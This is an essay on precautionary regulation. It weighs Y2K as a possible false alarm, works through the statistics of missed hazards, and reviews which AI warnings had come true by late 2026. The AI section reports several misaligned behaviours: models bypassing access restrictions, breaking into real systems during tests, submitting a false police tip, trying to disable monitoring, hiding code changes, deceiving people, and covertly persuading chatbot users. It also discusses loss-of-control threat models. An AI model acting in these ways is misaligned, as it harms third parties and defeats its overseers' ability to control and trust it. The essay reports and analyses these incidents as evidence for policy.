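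### The one memo that proved right

Anderson first came across the bug in 1986, while working for a bank that was replacing its main accounting system. His boss noticed that the new software stored only the last two digits of each year, and warned that it would start to fail in 1999. The bank could use the system for at most four years before it had to start removing it. The board had already approved the plan, and senior managers would not tolerate opposition. Anderson's boss resigned a few months later, and the bank eventually spent a fortune fixing the problem.

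The managers look foolish in hindsight, but we don't know what other warnings they had received. Suppose that 40 equally convincing memos had predicted disaster and only this one came true. Acting on all of them would have been worthwhile only if the loss avoided was more than 40 times the cost of acting on one. If five had come true, eight times the cost would have been enough. In this case the managers probably were at fault, because anyone could have easily confirmed the date format. Most warnings about health hazards are much harder to check.

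A forecast written down in advance is better evidence of what people could reasonably have believed. In July 1998 Anderson gave Cambridge University his estimates of what the bug would do:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption across Britain | 5% |
| Lesser but still significant disruption | 15% |
| Disruption caused indirectly by business failures abroad | 60% |
| No measurable damage to the economy | 20% |

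The result was closest to the last of these. That doesn't show that 20% was too low, since events with a 20% probability should happen one time in five. But with 50 such forecasts, we could check whether about ten came true.

### The missing denominator

Suppose regulators receive 1,000 warnings, of which 50 concern real hazards, and they act in time on 30 of the 50. A historian's book about only the other 20 would show regulators always failing, although they dealt with 60% of the real hazards. A critic's book about only needless restrictions would be equally one-sided.

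The histories of the 20 missed hazards also cannot show whether a stricter rule would have been better, because they don't include the harmless products it would have restricted. Suppose a stricter rule would have caught 15 of the 20. It would probably also have restricted more of the 950 harmless products. If it had restricted 50 more, there would have been about three needless restrictions for each additional hazard caught. If it had restricted 500 more, there would have been about 33.

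Nobody knows the number of warnings, partly because it is unclear what counts as one. In late 1998 and early 1999, forecasters expected the Year 2000 bug to affect 2–3% of embedded chips, the small processors built into other equipment. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, reports that tests late in 1999 suggested a rate of 0.001%. Counting the whole bug as one warning makes it true, because some systems did fail, but counting each suspected chip separately makes nearly all the warnings false.

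### Undecided cases

Of the 88 alleged false alarms that Hansen and colleagues examined, 32 were undecided. Later evidence can settle such cases either way, but it will often identify the real hazards first, because harm is easier to prove than safety.

Eight patients were enough to link DES to a rare cancer, which affected fewer than one in 1,000 of the exposed daughters. Clearing a harmless drug of the same suspicion would take far more people. If researchers followed 3,000 exposed daughters into adulthood and found no cases, they could say with 95% confidence only that the risk was below about one in 1,000. At a risk of exactly one in 1,000, the chance of finding no cases would be

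(1 − 1/1,000)^3,000 ≈ 5%.

To rule out a risk of one in 100,000, they would need about 300,000 daughters.

This difference can distort any count made before all the cases are settled. Suppose there are 100 undecided alarms, half of them real. After 20 years, researchers have confirmed 30 of the 50 real hazards but cleared only 10 of the 50 harmless products. False alarms then make up 25% of the settled cases, although the true share is 50%. The bias can go the other way if a disease takes decades to appear, as mesothelioma does, because the product may seem safe in the meantime.

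### Why successful prevention looks like a false alarm

No harm follows whether a regulator removes a real hazard in time or acts against one that never existed. An uneventful outcome after a precaution is therefore weak evidence about whether the precaution was necessary, a problem sometimes called the prevention paradox.

Suppose a hazard has a 50% chance of being real, and precautions would prevent any visible harm from it nine times out of ten. People take the precautions and nothing goes wrong. The probability that the hazard was real is now

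(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) = 47%,

which is only slightly lower than before.

We learn more from a place that took no precautions. Suppose it had only a 20% chance of escaping visible harm if the hazard was real. If it does escape, the probability that the hazard was real falls from 50% to 17%. But if other people's precautions protected it, its chance of escaping might have been 70%, and the probability falls only to 41%. Much of the argument about the Year 2000 bug is over how far repairs in some countries protected the rest.

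### The Year 2000 bug

In the 1960s and 1970s, programmers saved scarce computer storage by recording years with two digits, so many systems would treat 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent an estimated $300–500 billion to find and fix the affected systems, and only minor disruptions occurred when the date changed. In its coverage of the European Environment Agency's first volume, edie reported that the millennium bug was a possible false alarm for future study.

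John Koskinen, who coordinated the White House's preparations, saw the quiet result as a sign that the repairs had worked, according to USINFO's *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000). But the economist John Quiggin argues in *The Y2K scare* (2005) that most of the spending was wasted, and that organisations should have repaired their most critical systems and fixed the others only if they failed. He had made similar arguments in newspapers in 1999, before the outcome was known.

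Quiggin's main evidence comes from countries and organisations that prepared less. Italy's official committee on the bug first met in February 1999. That month, *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, reported that over 90% of American doctors' offices and half of small and medium-sized businesses had yet to address the bug. Neither Italy nor small American businesses reported serious trouble in January 2000.

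The UN-backed International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000) compared spending in 50 countries, using the number of telephone lines as a rough measure of how many automated systems each country had. Spending ranged from $318 per line in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria. The Center found no significant differences in outcomes between early and late starters.

Italy spent $97 per line and the United States $195, according to figures from the Center's report quoted in *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017). Those figures cover only 1999, when the United States spent about $34 billion of an estimated total of $100 billion, so the real gap was probably wider. But Italy still spent $2.5 billion that year, so the comparison can't show what would have happened without any preparation, only what happened with less.

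There are three main objections to Quiggin's comparison:

- **Some countries depended less on computers.** The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) made this point about developing countries, Russia and eastern Europe. Quiggin considers it absurd for Italy. He also points out that countries with older computers should have had more trouble, because those were the machines most likely to have the bug.
- **Late starters benefited from other people's work.** In 1996, experts expected repairs to cost $1–2 per line of program code, but automated tools eventually reduced this to a few cents. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* notes that suppliers also distributed software fixes worldwide. Quiggin asks why Australia didn't wait too. That might have been sensible for Australia, but every country could not have waited, because someone had to develop the fixes.
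- **Many failures went unreported.** The Senate committee found that 32 countries, including Britain and Germany, had reported no incidents on the Center's website, although reliable news services had reported incidents there. Companies had no incentive to publicise problems they could quietly fix.

Anderson's survey of Cambridge University avoids some of these difficulties because he published it three weeks before the date change. The university had more than 100 departments and colleges, with equipment ranging from office computers to particle accelerators. Staff could fix most of the affected systems by resetting the date. They replaced others, including door controls and burglar alarms, but Anderson found no bug that would have seriously disrupted the university if staff had ignored it until January. If an electronic door lock failed, for example, someone could fit an ordinary one in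 half an hour.

However, manufacturers had already supplied fixes for the most expensive affected equipment, such as scanners. The survey is therefore good evidence of what would have happened if Cambridge had done nothing, but not of what would have happened if the manufacturers had also done nothing.

Quiggin also thinks the evidence was clear by mid-1999. Gartner, a consultancy, had estimated that 35% of failures would occur that year, as computers began to process dates in 2000. Nobody had reported a failure in a critical system, so Quiggin's best estimate for 2000 was zero. But if there were going to be six critical failures, each with a 35% chance of happening in 1999, the chance of seeing none that year would be 0.65⁶, or about 8%. The lack of reported failures was strong evidence against hundreds of critical failures, but not against a handful. It was also weak evidence about devices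 that used only the current date.

Engineers could test those devices by setting their clocks forward, which provided unusually direct evidence of what would happen without repairs. When Chrysler tried this at a car plant, the security system kept anyone from entering or leaving. A Swedish nuclear reactor shut down. Kraft, the food company, tested 832 industrial controllers and found date-related problems in only about three. These examples come from Thomas, who had led the international Year 2000 consultancy at Deloitte & Touche and so had an interest in defending the work. They suggest the faults were real but much less common than many people had feared.

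Waiting for faults to appear before fixing them works well when a ticket machine stops, but badly when a system keeps producing plausible but wrong answers. From January 2000, a computer system used in nine British hospitals miscalculated pregnant women's ages. More than 150 women received incorrect results from screening for Down's syndrome, and some at high risk were told they needed no further tests. Staff discovered the error only after a health visitor noticed an unusual number of babies with the condition.

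The evidence is fairly good that checking every device in every small organisation for the Y2K bug was wasteful. But it cannot show what would have happened if banks, utilities and software suppliers had done nothing, because the repairs they made also benefited less prepared countries and firms. The bug was a real hazard, and at least part of the response was excessive.

### Nineteen false alarms for every real hazard

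Even an exact count of both errors would not show how cautious a regulator should be, because that also depends on how the cost of acting compares with the harm avoided. Under the rule p > C/H, a regulator acts when the probability of harm (p) exceeds the cost of acting (C) divided by the harm avoided (H). If the harm is 20 times the cost, the threshold is 5%. At that probability, a regulator who acts on 20 warnings spends 20C and prevents, on average, one harm worth 20C, so the policy breaks even with 19 false alarms for every real hazard.

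That ratio applies to the weakest warnings worth acting on. The other warnings will have better evidence, so the ratio for all restrictions together should be lower.

Suppose again that 50 of 1,000 warnings are real, and that a timely restriction prevents all the harm. The table compares several regulators by the cost of their restrictions plus the harm from the hazards they miss.

| Regulator | Real hazards restricted | False positives | Total cost |
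|---|---|---|---|
| Judges evidence well | 45 | 1 | 146C |
| Waits for near-certainty | 10 | 1 | 811C |
| Acts on fairly weak evidence | 48 | 252 | 340C |
| Restricts everything | 50 | 950 | 1,000C |
| Never acts | 0 | 0 | 1,000C |

The first two regulators have the same number of false positives, but one has good judgement and the other takes too little precaution. The third has 252 times as many false positives as the second and still does much better. We therefore cannot tell whether regulators struck the right balance from finding only a few regulatory false positives among the 88 cases. We would also need to know how many hazards they missed and how strong the evidence was when they decided not to act.

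### Errors of very different sizes

The table treats all missed hazards as equally harmful, and all restrictions as equally harmful too, but a few cases can account for most of the total harm on either side. Asbestos may eventually kill at least 250,000 people in the EU, while the 1976 swine flu vaccine killed about 25 Americans, yet each counts as one error. The cases that call for extra precaution, according to Persson (2016), include those where avoiding a false negative is more important than avoiding a false positive. That is sensible, but it requires judging how much is at stake in each case.

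The Year 2000 bug could have a similar effect on the cost of false positives. Even after allowing for inflation, worldwide spending on the bug was several hundred times the cost of the swine flu programme and its lawsuits. If all of it counted as mistaken precaution, it would far exceed the cost of the four false positives that Hansen and Tickner identified. But much of the spending was useful, and some only brought forward purchases that organisations would have made anyway.

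Who suffers the damage also matters. Phillimore and Davison (2002), in *A precautionary tale*, point out that companies and governments that routinely oppose environmental precaution championed action on the Year 2000 bug. One likely reason is that a company that ignored the bug would suffer much of the damage itself, whereas workers and their families suffered most of the damage from asbestos.

Managers had reasons to overspend on Y2K repairs. Quiggin explains that a manager who argued against repairs would gain little if proved right but could be blamed for any failure. American companies that skipped the repairs also risked losing lawsuits, while nobody was likely to sue a company for spending too much. These incentives would produce more false positives, whereas those of the asbestos industry would produce more missed hazards. The error rate in one field may therefore be a poor guide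 to the rate in another.

Many of the losses caused by precaution are never recorded. Nobody can list the products that companies abandoned because of a mistaken rule, or the people who would have benefited from them. Even direct spending can escape scrutiny. Australia spent an estimated A$12 billion on the Year 2000 bug, but Quiggin found that the 17-page official account contained no comparison of costs with benefits. Some of the harm from missed hazards is just as hard to see, such as the few IQ points that a child lost to leaded petrol.

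### A study that would do better

A better study would start with warnings instead of disasters or scares. One possible design has six steps:

1. Choose a period at least 30 years ago and collect every warning that meets a fixed definition, from sources such as letters to regulators, committee minutes and scientific journals.
2. Draw a random sample, so that forgotten warnings have the same chance of selection as famous ones.
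3. Give assessors only the documents available at the time, and ask them to estimate the probability of harm, its likely size and the cost of acting.
4. Record what regulators did and when, including decisions to wait for more research.
5. Ask different assessors to estimate from current evidence how likely each hazard is to be real. They should use the same standard of proof for harm and safety, and report undecided cases as a range.
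6. Estimate what each decision cost and who paid, using places that decided differently as a comparison where possible.

Researchers could then apply several decision rules to the estimates from step 3 and see which would have led to the lowest total cost.

Earlier studies have used parts of this design. Garnett and Parsons found their 15 cases by searching the EU's official database of laws and court decisions, which is better than relying on famous disasters. But they selected cases to suit their theoretical questions, not at random, and a database of laws leaves out warnings that never led to a law. The 100-risk comparison of Europe and the United States used random selection, but it started from lists of risks and did not date the warnings or check which were right.

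The sample of warnings would have to be large. If 5% of warnings are real, a sample of 100 would contain only about five real hazards. If regulators had missed two of those five, the 95% confidence interval for the share they miss would run from about 5% to 85%. With 1,000 warnings and 20 of 50 real hazards missed, the interval would narrow to about 26–55%.

Even this study would miss warnings that nobody wrote down, and assessors would recognise asbestos or thalidomide however carefully researchers hid the outcome. It would also still be hard to estimate how much harm a successful precaution prevented. Regulators could make that easier in future by introducing some restrictions at different times in different regions, as long as the delay would not expose people to serious or irreversible harm.

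## Which warnings about AI have been borne out so far?

Warnings about AI are too recent to judge with 30 years of hindsight, but some were specific enough to check already. In the table below, a warning counts as borne out if the predicted behaviour or harm has appeared, even on a small scale. It counts as not borne out if the event it concerned has passed without the feared effect. The seven warnings are prominent ones, not a random sample, so we can't use them to estimate how often AI warnings are right.

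| Warning | Date | Verdict by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 would help people mass-produce fake news and spam | February 2019 | Not borne out |
| Deepfakes would disrupt the 2024 elections | January 2024 | Not borne out |
| AI would become better than people at persuasion | October 2023 | Borne out for text conversations |
| Chatbots could shift people's opinions without their noticing | 2023 | Undecided |
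| AI would increase attacks on known software flaws by 2027 | May 2025 | Borne out |
| AI systems would take harmful actions that nobody intended | June 2016 | Borne out, with little harm so far |
| People would lose control of far more capable machines | 1951 | Undecided |

### GPT-2 and the 2024 elections

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several plausible paragraphs from a short prompt. The company warned that people might use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam, so it released only a small version at first. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

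The staged release was probably not what prevented misuse. Two recent Brown University graduates had built and published their own copy of the full model in August, using about $50,000 worth of computing, and no wave of fake news followed.

The warning fits later models better. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had stopped five covert propaganda campaigns that used its models, although none seemed to have gained much of an audience by doing so. Someone who reads the 2019 warning as about language models in general could therefore call it partly right. The precaution did little harm, since researchers had to wait less than nine months.

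In January 2024 the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation, including AI-generated misinformation, as the most severe global risk of the next two years, when billions of people would be voting. That month, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a call in which an AI-generated imitation of Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. US regulators soon ruled that calls using AI-generated voices were illegal without the recipient's consent, and 20 technology companies promised to work against deceptive AI content in elections.

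In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan found that half of the 78 cases were not meant to deceive. They argued that people could have made most of the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around that year's major elections. Neither source measured the effect on votes, and both would miss fakes that nobody recognised. But the predicted disruption would have been hard to overlook, so it probably did not happen. This conclusion covers only 2024, because fake audio and video have since become cheaper and more convincing.

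### Open and covert persuasion

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted in October 2023 that AI would be capable of "superhuman persuasion" well before it had superhuman general intelligence. Two months later OpenAI listed persuasion among the risks it would track in new models. It dropped persuasion from that list in April 2025.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader. British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics and spent an average of eight paid hours on research. Compared with a chat on a neutral subject, the debaters moved opinions by about 8 points and AI moved them by about 13.

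AI's advantage came from the volume of text it produced. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Persuaders who made more checkable claims changed more minds, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones.

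AI was also better than professional canvassers at raising money for charity. When participants could donate part of a £1 bonus, a conversation with AI increased the average gift by about 21 pence compared with a neutral chat, and one with a canvasser by about 7 pence. However, most of the effect on opinions faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again 5 to 10 months later.

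These conversations were openly persuasive, and the participants were paid to take part. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues warned in 2023 that a chatbot could also influence its users without their noticing. In their experiment, an opinionated writing assistant changed both what people wrote about social media and what they thought of it.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested covert persuasion in something closer to everyday use. They gave 3,160 American voters a custom-built chatbot, let them get used to it for four weeks, and then divided them at random into three groups:

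- **Covert.** For eight weeks the chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever it could do so without arousing suspicion.
- **Open.** The chatbot behaved normally for eight weeks, and the user then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.
- **Control.** The chatbot behaved normally throughout.

In a hypothetical vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, covert persuasion shifted support by 1 percentage point (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7), compared with 21 points for the single open conversation.

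Those 21 points can't be compared with the 13 in the British study, because they measure how many people changed sides rather than how far the average opinion moved. Velez and colleagues also report average movement on a scale from 1 to 5. The open conversation moved opinions by 0.49 points, or about 12% of the scale's four-point range, and covert persuasion moved them by 0.05 points, or about 1%.

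| Persuader | Average shift, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|
| AI, one open conversation (Hackenburg and colleagues) | 13% |
| Elite debaters, one open conversation (Hackenburg and colleagues) | 8% |
| AI, one open conversation (Velez and colleagues) | 12% |
| AI, eight weeks of covert persuasion (Velez and colleagues) | 1% |

The two studies' findings on open persuasion therefore match closely. Covert persuasion was weak partly because the chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the covert group never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the platform.

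Lack of exposure explains only part of the gap. Being in the covert group raised the chance of hearing the assigned argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect by that increase gives 0.034/0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations for those who heard it, about a fifth of the 0.36 from an open conversation. A passing mention evidently persuades much less than a sustained argument.

The warning about covert persuasion remains undecided because this was one experiment on one issue, and the chatbot's instruction was deliberately restrained. A company could push harder or train the model to persuade, but doing so would be easier to catch, since users rated even this restrained chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it. Still, a shift of one point would be enough to decide a close election.

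### AI-assisted cyberattacks

In May 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre forecast that by 2027 AI tools would "almost certainly" increase attacks on systems whose owners had not installed security fixes. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI would transform hacking within months.

On 3 November 2026 the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that software companies were fixing hundreds of flaws at a time, but that experts had not yet observed a matching rise in attacks.

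Three weeks after Horne's warning, Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC had seen more AI-assisted attacks since September, in several sectors. The attackers used software designed for security testing, which lets AI agents search a network for weaknesses quickly, exhaustively and at little cost. The increase had evidently begun before Horne's warning, so even a specialist agency needed weeks to recognise it.

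The NCSC is judging its own forecast here, and "marked rise" doesn't give a number. Still, the details match its prediction. None of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new, and the FBI had separately warned about Artex, the most prominent of the tools. I would count the warning as borne out, about 16 months after the forecast.

The NCSC also thinks that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it saw. By the rule p > C/H, basic security was worth its cost long before anyone could be sure about AI. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) gives a newer warning that will be easy to check, predicting AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, so by November 2028.

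### Models acting outside their instructions

In June 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues warned in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that AI systems might cause damaging side effects, or meet a goal as literally specified in ways their designers did not want. Amodei and Olah later helped found Anthropic, which has now documented such behaviour in its own models.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of incident involving its model Claude:

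- It exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- It worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee.
- It used link-shortening services to get around limits on the tool it used to fetch web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. In one case, on 18 July, Anthropic had asked a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The model filled in a Philadelphia police website's form about an unsolved murder, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026). *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (IANS, 2026) quotes the model's entry, "I recall seeing someone matching the description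 in the area".

The task made this mistake easy to make, because the instructions told the model to act on real websites. The mistake is weaker evidence of a model disregarding its limits than the cases in which Claude worked around a restriction. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent the tip, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The company has since cut off live web access in its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

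Anthropic considers the October cases much less severe than those it disclosed in July, when it revealed that models including Claude Mythos 5 had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the break-ins to a misunderstanding with a testing partner, which left the test environment connected to the internet. The models had been told to attack something, so they might have believed the targets were simulated. But when Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the target was real, Mythos 5 still attacked it.

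A former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA describes a similar incident involving OpenAI in Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026). During an evaluation, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and took more than 17,000 actions before the platform contained them. OpenAI did not realise for several days that its agents were responsible.

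The behaviour predicted in the 2016 warning has therefore occurred. None of these incidents is known to have done serious damage, and the behaviour appeared mostly in tests, where companies look for it.

### Loss of control

The warning with the highest stakes, that people will lose control of AI, is also the oldest. In 1951 Alan Turing said that once machines could think, we should expect them at some stage "to take control". Today the worry is that AI systems far more capable than people will pursue goals of their own and that nobody will be able to stop them. No such systems exist yet, so the warning has not yet been tested.

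Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), writing for Anthropic, put the risk that its models' misaligned actions would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". That assessment covered the models in use in summer 2025, which were weaker than those involved in the 2026 incidents.

Anthropic later argued that the break-ins fell well short of a loss of control because the models stuck to the exercises they had been given, worked alone and never tried to conceal what they had done. This reasoning suggests that evidence for the warning would require a system to keep pursuing a goal after its operators tried to stop it, and to hide its actions or enlist other copies of itself to help. The evidence would be stronger if this happened in ordinary use and the operators took days to regain control.

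Some warnings about AI have been partly borne out. In constructed test scenarios, Anthropic has found agents altering records and hiding a code change. The Oman Observer article describes an Anthropic agent that invented identities to trick a person into running malicious code.

The warning would be weakened if far more capable systems had wide access to computers and money for several years and did none of this. That evidence would be much stronger if the people monitoring them had regularly caught examples planted as tests. Monitoring that takes days to detect a break-in, or months to report a false police tip, is not yet good enough for a lack of detected incidents to be reassuring.

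If Anyone Builds It's *Will there be warning shots?*, written to accompany a 2025 book that calls for a halt to frontier AI development, argues that clear evidence may never come in time. A system intelligent enough to take control would not make a clumsy attempt first, and people would dismiss the failures of weaker systems as contrived or unimportant. If that is right, uneventful years should reassure us only slightly. Suppose someone gives the hazard a 20% chance of being real, and thinks a real one would produce a clear warning only 30% of the time. After a period without a warning, the probability falls to

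(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8) ≈ 15%.

The same argument makes the warning hard to refute, but it isn't by itself a reason to raise the 20% figure. That figure has to be based on evidence about how the systems behave and how well people can correct them.

### Forecasts that expected too little

Most forecasters have underestimated the pace of AI progress, which affects how soon the question of control becomes urgent. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting world events) and the general public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, while company leaders slightly overestimated it.

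Todd had expected faster progress than most, but he also underestimated it. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, and models reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year, but by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July.

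The forecasts all cover the same 18 months, so a single surprise about the pace of progress could account for many of the misses. They also concern AI's capabilities and revenue, not the harm it causes. Models became much better at writing after GPT-2 and much better at persuasion after 2023, but the feared effects on politics still lagged behind. Todd's review gives good reason to expect dangerous capabilities earlier than most forecasts suggest, but it is weak evidence about how much damage will follow.

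### Two precautionary acts of 2026

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that people had expected a major improvement in handling tasks without human help. OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what it was asked to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

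OpenAI had measured the behaviour directly, so the main uncertainty is how much it would have harmed users. The delay seems to have been a modest inconvenience, since customers waited about a month for a better successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November. The delay was probably worthwhile if even a small share of users would have suffered serious losses from an agent that deceived them.

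That is a judgement about the decision, not its outcome, because nobody can observe what GPT-6.1 would have done in public. Outside researchers could narrow the possibilities if OpenAI let them test it. Cancelling a release also does not prevent accidents inside the company, such as the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during an evaluation.

The other act is harder to assess. On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict sales abroad, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The models became available again on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).

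A withdrawal of 19 days could mean that Anthropic quickly fixed a real problem, that officials realised there was none, or that they let a hazard back onto the market. To tell which, we would need to know what harm the officials suspected, how strong their evidence was and what changed before the models returned. If nothing changed, continued use since 1 July without the suspected harm would suggest a false alarm, though not prove it. If Anthropic added safeguards, the absence of harm could equally mean that the precaution worked.

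## How far does the older record carry over to AI?

People who want early regulation of AI often compare it to tobacco and fossil fuels, two industries that used scientific doubt to delay action against real hazards. Their opponents prefer examples of restrictions that did more harm than good, such as US controls on encryption software. Either comparison is useful only if AI shares the features that made delay or restriction so harmful in the older case.

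### The case for acting early

The argument from history has four steps:

1. Makers of dangerous products have demanded proof of harm before accepting regulation, which delayed action for decades.
2. Evidence about AI is incomplete and biased, partly because AI companies produce much of it themselves.
3. A government that waits for strong evidence will therefore miss some real hazards.
4. It should start regulating sooner, above all with rules that produce better evidence.

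Tobacco and oil companies delayed regulation. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who had helped with its campaign, later wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1968 study for the American Petroleum Institute that linked carbon dioxide to rising temperatures and melting ice caps. In 1980 the institute published a booklet that played down the risk, six months after an engineer had told its task force that climate change could "bring world economic growth to a halt".

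But people remember both of these warnings because they were correct. Companies defend safe products too, so an AI company's resistance to regulation is weak evidence about whether a hazard is real.

The evidence about AI has gaps. Companies choose which tests to run and which results to publish, and researchers tend to study the harms that are easiest to measure. Some lawyers warn companies about putting safety concerns in writing, because an engineer's email could lose them a lawsuit. In a 2024 index cited by Bommasani and colleagues, 14 major developers averaged 31% for openness about how they reduce risks and 15% for openness about their models' effects once in use.

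But AI companies have also published results that tobacco companies would have hidden. OpenAI reported that its o1 model tried to disable its monitoring in 5% of tests where it had reason to expect a shutdown. Bommasani and colleagues stress that they do not attribute the tobacco industry's motives to AI developers. The gaps in what AI companies disclose are a good reason to require disclosure, but they are not evidence that the companies are hiding a danger.

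The case for rules that produce evidence is stronger. A food regulator can ban an ingredient or make companies list it on the label. A ban needs good evidence of harm because it takes the ingredient away from everyone, but a lack of evidence is a reason to require a label sooner, since a label costs little and helps people find out more.

Supporters of early action have proposed 15 measures of this sort for AI. Governments would set up institutes to study the risks. Developers would register their most advanced models, assess the dangers, let outsiders check their assessments, and report serious incidents. They would also document their security, computing power and shutdown procedures. Courts could compare a company's safety documents with those of its competitors, which would discourage companies from treating the documents as a formality.

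Critics object that so much paperwork is a burden and prepares the way for stricter rules. Supporters reply that the largest developers have already promised to take the most demanding steps on the list, and that stricter rules would follow only if the evidence persuaded lawmakers. The second reply is incomplete, because governments also tighten rules for political reasons. Still, the older record supports gathering evidence more clearly than it supports any other precautionary measure. British officials found insufficient evidence against asbestos in 1912 and 1917, but did not order the survey that could have provided enough.

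The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the choice between acting and waiting as an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may adopt useless or harmful rules, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed. These are the familiar risks of a regulatory false positive and a missed hazard. Reporting and testing ease the dilemma, but a hazard could still arrive before the evidence.

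For that reason, Bommasani and colleagues want policymakers to count simulations, theory and historical comparisons as evidence, as well as observed harm. They point out that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do great damage. That example makes their case look stronger than it is, because physicists can calculate the energy of a nuclear explosion, but no comparable theory predicts what a more capable AI system will do.

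### The case for waiting

Casado (2024) argues in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* that governments should rely on existing rules until researchers understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to that of older computer systems. Martin Casado works for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI. He cites the warnings about GPT-2 and the 2024 election deepfakes as false alarms, and neither came true at the time. His claim that far more powerful models had had "minimal effects on the threat landscape" looks weaker after the rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks in autumn 2026.

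Measuring marginal risk is sensible, because restricting a chatbot achieves little if a search engine already supplies the same dangerous instructions. Bommasani and colleagues recommend the same test, but when the marginal risk is unknown, they would require more information, while Casado would hold off on new kinds of regulation until it is known. His condition may never be met if companies control the information researchers need. Robert Kehoe set a similar condition for leaded petrol, and for 40 years the industry funded all the research that could have met it.

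Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who examined the 2024 deepfakes, make a more detailed case against precaution in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did. Factories gained little from electric power for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central generating station opened, until owners reorganised production around it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. If change is this slow, people will have time to notice problems and correct them.

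This argument works better for jobs than for crime. In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. They rely instead on resilience, making society better able to withstand harm and recover from it. For example, governments could help hospitals and power companies find their software flaws, or screen orders for synthetic DNA. Both measures would be useful even if the attacker had no AI.

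They contrast this with nonproliferation, which tries to keep powerful AI in few hands. Nuclear nonproliferation is at least partly enforceable because weapons need enriched uranium or plutonium, both of which are hard to obtain. AI has no equivalent bottleneck, and freely downloadable models are only months behind the best closed ones. A policy that depends on keeping models secret could therefore fail suddenly after a leak or a technical breakthrough.

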